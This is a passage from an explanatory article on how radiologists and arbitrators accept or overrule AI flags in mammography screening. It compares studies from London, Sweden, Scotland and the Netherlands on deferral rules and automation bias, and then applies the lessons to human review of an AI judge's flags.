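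The researchers counted a woman as having cancer if doctors diagnosed it within 39 months of the X-ray. The table's counts are calculated from the reported percentages. "Flagged" means at least one of the two readers wanted to recall the woman.

| | Women | Two people: flagged | Two people: recalled | Person and AI: flagged | Person and AI: recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer found at this screening | 352 | 352 | 326 | 349 | 325 |
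| Interval cancer | 136 | 21 | 8 | 44 | 12 |
| Cancer found at the next screening | 235 | 30 | 13 | 80 | 19 |
| No cancer | 44,879 | about 3,900 | about 1,600 | about 5,300 | about 1,400 |

Before arbitration, the workflow with the AI had flagged 70 more women with cancer than the workflow with two people. After arbitration, the difference was nine, which could easily be due to chance. The AI had flagged many women whose cancers the original screening missed, but the arbitrators decided not to recall most of them. They also dismissed nearly three quarters of the false alarms, so the final recall rate was about the same in both workflows (3.9% and 4.2%).

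The arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer and 2,307 who didn't. The original screening had found 13 of the 93 cancers. Another 28 were interval cancers, and 52 were found at the next screening.

The arbitrators overruled only about 4% of the AI's flags on cancers that the original readers had also seen. The AI had also flagged about 105 of the 371 women whose cancers were found later, but the arbitrators overruled it on 80 of them, or 76%. They overruled 74% of its flags on women without cancer, so their decisions hardly distinguished the later cancers from false alarms. The later cancers were especially hard to recognize because this group included only those that the original readers and their panel had missed.

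The 93 decisions were not necessarily all careless. Experts had marked where the cancer was for 84 of the women, and in 36 of those cases the AI had marked only the wrong places. It had correctly predicted cancer, but an arbitrator who examined the marked areas would have found nothing. In 24 cases the AI had marked only the cancer, and in another 20 it had marked the cancer along with other areas. The remaining four women each had more than one cancer, of which the AI had found one.

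Earlier X-rays may also have misled the arbitrators. About 75% of the 93 women had one on file, compared with about half of all cases that went to arbitration in the AI workflow. Only people use the earlier images, which should help them dismiss harmless features that haven't changed in years. But Warren, Venton and colleagues suggest that the images may also have led the arbitrators to dismiss cancers that had not visibly changed.

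Following the AI in all 2,400 cases would have led to about 25 false recalls for each additional woman with cancer recalled, and further tests might not have found every cancer. The workflow's actual recalls included about four false recalls per cancer.

Replacing the second reader also moved work to the arbitrators. Arbitrations rose by 53% overall, and by 142% at the center that arbitrates only disagreements. The researchers estimate that total reading time would still fall by 40%, assuming an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading. Roy, Sossavi and Molière warn in their review, *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, that replacing a reader "may simply displace labour to the arbitration room".

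### Live screening in Sweden and Scotland

In Sweden's ScreenTrustCAD trial, the reviewers' decisions affected patients, whereas the London arbitrators knew that theirs would not. Two radiologists and an AI read the X-rays of 54,991 women, and a flag from any of the three sent the case to a consensus discussion. *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, by Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, reports what happened to the flagged cases.

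| Who flagged the X-ray | Women flagged | Recalled | Cancers found | Share of recalled women with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 | 22% |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 | 3.4% |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 | 25% |
| Both radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 | 2.5% |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 | 34.2% |

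The radiologists recalled women three times as often when only a colleague had flagged them as when only the AI had, yet the AI-only flags led to twice as many cancer diagnoses. They also gave little weight to the absence of an AI flag. When both radiologists had flagged a woman and the AI hadn't, the discussions led to 351 false recalls and nine cancer diagnoses.

The 86 women the radiologists recalled after only the AI flagged them may have had the clearest signs of cancer, and the other 1,800 could have had a much lower cancer rate than 22%. The 22% therefore doesn't show that the radiologists should have recalled many more of these women. In London, where the follow-up is complete, about 4% of the women whose AI flags the arbitrators overruled had cancer. The Swedish researchers had yet to analyze later cancers among the women who were not recalled. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust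 mammography AI software?* reports that the researchers also acknowledge the low recall rate may reflect less obvious signs of cancer rather than distrust of the AI.

In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026), a service in Aberdeen showed no one the AI's results until the ordinary process had finished. Senior readers then reviewed 1,345 women whom the AI had flagged but double reading had not recalled. They recalled 55, of whom 11 had cancer. Ordinary screening had found 106 cancers among the 10,889 women in the study, so the extra review found about 10% more, with 44 false recalls. An arbitrator had already reviewed four of the 11 women whose cancers the extra review found, and had decided not to recall them.

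The senior readers dismissed the other 1,290 flags, more than half of them because nothing had changed since an earlier X-ray. They spent no more than 30 seconds on 63% of the reviews. The researchers take this as a sign that experienced readers can quickly override an AI when it is wrong. That may be so, but the three-year follow-up needed to tell correct dismissals from mistakes isn't available yet.

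Adding the AI as an extra reader can only add flags, so it leads to more discussion and more recalls. Both increased in a German study of AI as a third reader, summarized in ReachMD's *AI as a Third Reader in Breast Cancer Screening* (2026), and the share of women found to have cancer rose from 0.68% to 0.75%.

The strongest evidence on later outcomes comes from Sweden's MASAI, a randomized trial with a different design, in which the AI's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read an X-ray. Among nearly 106,000 women, there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 with AI support and 1.76 with standard double reading, according to HealthDay (2026). The trial showed that AI support was not meaningfully worse by this measure, but it compared whole workflows, so it can't show how often radiologists were right when they disagreed with the AI.

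### Deferring when the AI's score is unreliable

None of these services escalates cases because the AI is unsure. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022; journal version 2023) tested a system that does. The system takes the score an existing AI gives an X-ray and decides whether to use the AI's answer or pass the case to clinicians.

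The researchers set the rule using past cases with known outcomes. For each AI score, they estimated whether the AI or the clinicians did better, weighting missed cancers relative to false alarms. They had few cancers to learn from, so they smoothed these estimates across neighboring scores. The system defers to the clinicians wherever the smoothed estimate favors them. This is the learning-to-defer rule described at the start, applied to a single score.

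They tested it on 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had a biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months.

| | Women with cancer recalled | Women without cancer cleared |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Double reading with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| Deferral, set to reduce false alarms | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| Deferral, set to find more cancers | 71.0% | 95.1% |

With the first setting, the system would have avoided about 200 false recalls, found at least as many cancers as double reading and cut the clinicians' workload by about two thirds. But the clinicians had read these X-rays years earlier as part of their normal work, so this test, like others with stored labels, can't show how people would read a queue of deferred cases or respond to a deferral message.

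The same paper also shows that deferral can fail. The researchers tried the method for tuberculosis with five commercial AI systems, and it reduced false alarms for three of them. For the other two, they showed that no rule based on the AI's score could have achieved a significant improvement.

A more recent Dutch study by Sarah Verboom and colleagues, described in RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), used a separate measure of the AI's uncertainty. They set the thresholds on half of 41,469 past examinations and tested them on the other half, again using old readings. The AI decided 38% of cases alone and left the rest to double reading, with almost no change in cancers found (6.6 per 1,000, compared with 6.7) or in recalls. The AI distinguished cancer from normal tissue much better when it was certain, with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.87 when it was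 uncertain.

### Radiologists who follow the AI and radiologists who ignore it

The panels in London and Sweden overruled the AI most of the time, but other experiments found nearly the opposite. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a BI-RADS category that the radiologists believed an AI had suggested. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives the results.

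| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Any wrong category counted as an error, though not all such errors are as serious as missing a cancer. The AI was also fictitious, and few real products would get every early case right and then 30% of later ones wrong.

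AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a July 2026 study by a team led by Yan Chen. Ten readers interpreted 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial AI, while the team tracked their eyes. On the 14 cancers the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. On the 14 normal cases where the AI had raised a false alarm, they cleared 39% with the AI, up from 21% without it. Readers also looked slightly less at the X-rays with missed cancers when they had the AI. They seem to have trusted the AI more when it flagged nothing than when it flagged a possible cancer. The study is small, and everyone worked without AI first, so the order may have affected the results.

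False alarms can still mislead less experienced readers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulges in the brain's arteries. When the AI raised a false alarm, the share of scans that inexperienced readers called unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%. For very experienced readers, it stayed at 63%.

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues varied whether professional radiologists saw an AI's predictions. Seeing the predictions did not improve the radiologists' performance on average. The radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight compared with their own, which researchers call automation neglect. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) found the same pattern in an experiment on how people use AI advice. Agarwal and colleagues concluded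 that, unless radiologists can learn to use the predictions better, it is usually best to give a case either to the AI or to a radiologist working alone. That favors escalating cases for blind review over showing every reviewer the AI's opinion.

Neglect and automation bias can occur in the same person, because a radiologist who always moves halfway toward the AI's answer will move too far when it is wrong and not far enough when it is right. It may also matter when radiologists see the AI's opinion. Those in the study by Dratsch and colleagues had a suggested category from the start, while the London arbitrators had already looked at the images and often had a colleague's opinion that the woman was healthy.

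How much people defer to AI can also change over time. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists in a hospital system that introduced an AI for detecting blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings at first, and 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking. Patient mortality did not change, but so many other things affect it that it is a weak test of which explanation is correct.

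### How far this applies to AI judges

The London arbitrators had an average of 13.5 years' experience and read about 6,000 examinations a year. Before the study, they reviewed 100 examples showing the AI's decision and the true outcome. People who review an AI judge's cases often have a few minutes of training, so it would be unwise to assume that they could remove three quarters of a judge's false alarms and lose so few of the obvious problems.

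Accuracy is even more misleading here than it was for Meta's chatbots, because cancer is so rare. In London, the AI flagged roughly 3,560 women, of whom about 440 had cancer. The final decisions on these women were right 74% of the time. A panel that dismissed every flag would have been right 88% of the time but missed all 440 cancers. Accuracy is also misleading when a judge looks for rare failures, such as an AI agent deleting a user's files, but not when it picks the better of two chatbot answers that are about equally likely to win.

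The costs differ as well. If a share p of dismissed flags are right, acting on them is worthwhile only if

cost of a missed problem / cost of a false alarm > (1 − p) / p.

For the flags the London arbitrators overruled, p is about 3.9%, so a missed cancer would have to be about 25 times as bad as a false recall to justify acting on them. Many people would say it is, though the required ratio is actually higher because the AI misplaced some of its marks. In a chatbot evaluation where both kinds of error distort the score equally, acting on such flags would make the labels worse. An operator looking for dangerous behavior might still want a second person to read the flagged cases.

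Outside medicine, operators can also check dismissed flags against later events. If a judge flags a piece of code as faulty and a reviewer overrules it, the operator can record the decision and see whether a bug turns up there within a few months. The London study is a reminder to also check whether the judge identified the right fault, since a program can fail for a reason that neither the judge nor the reviewer noticed. Warren, Venton and colleagues suggest showing readers the outcomes so that they learn when to trust the AI, and an operator could do the same for reviewers.
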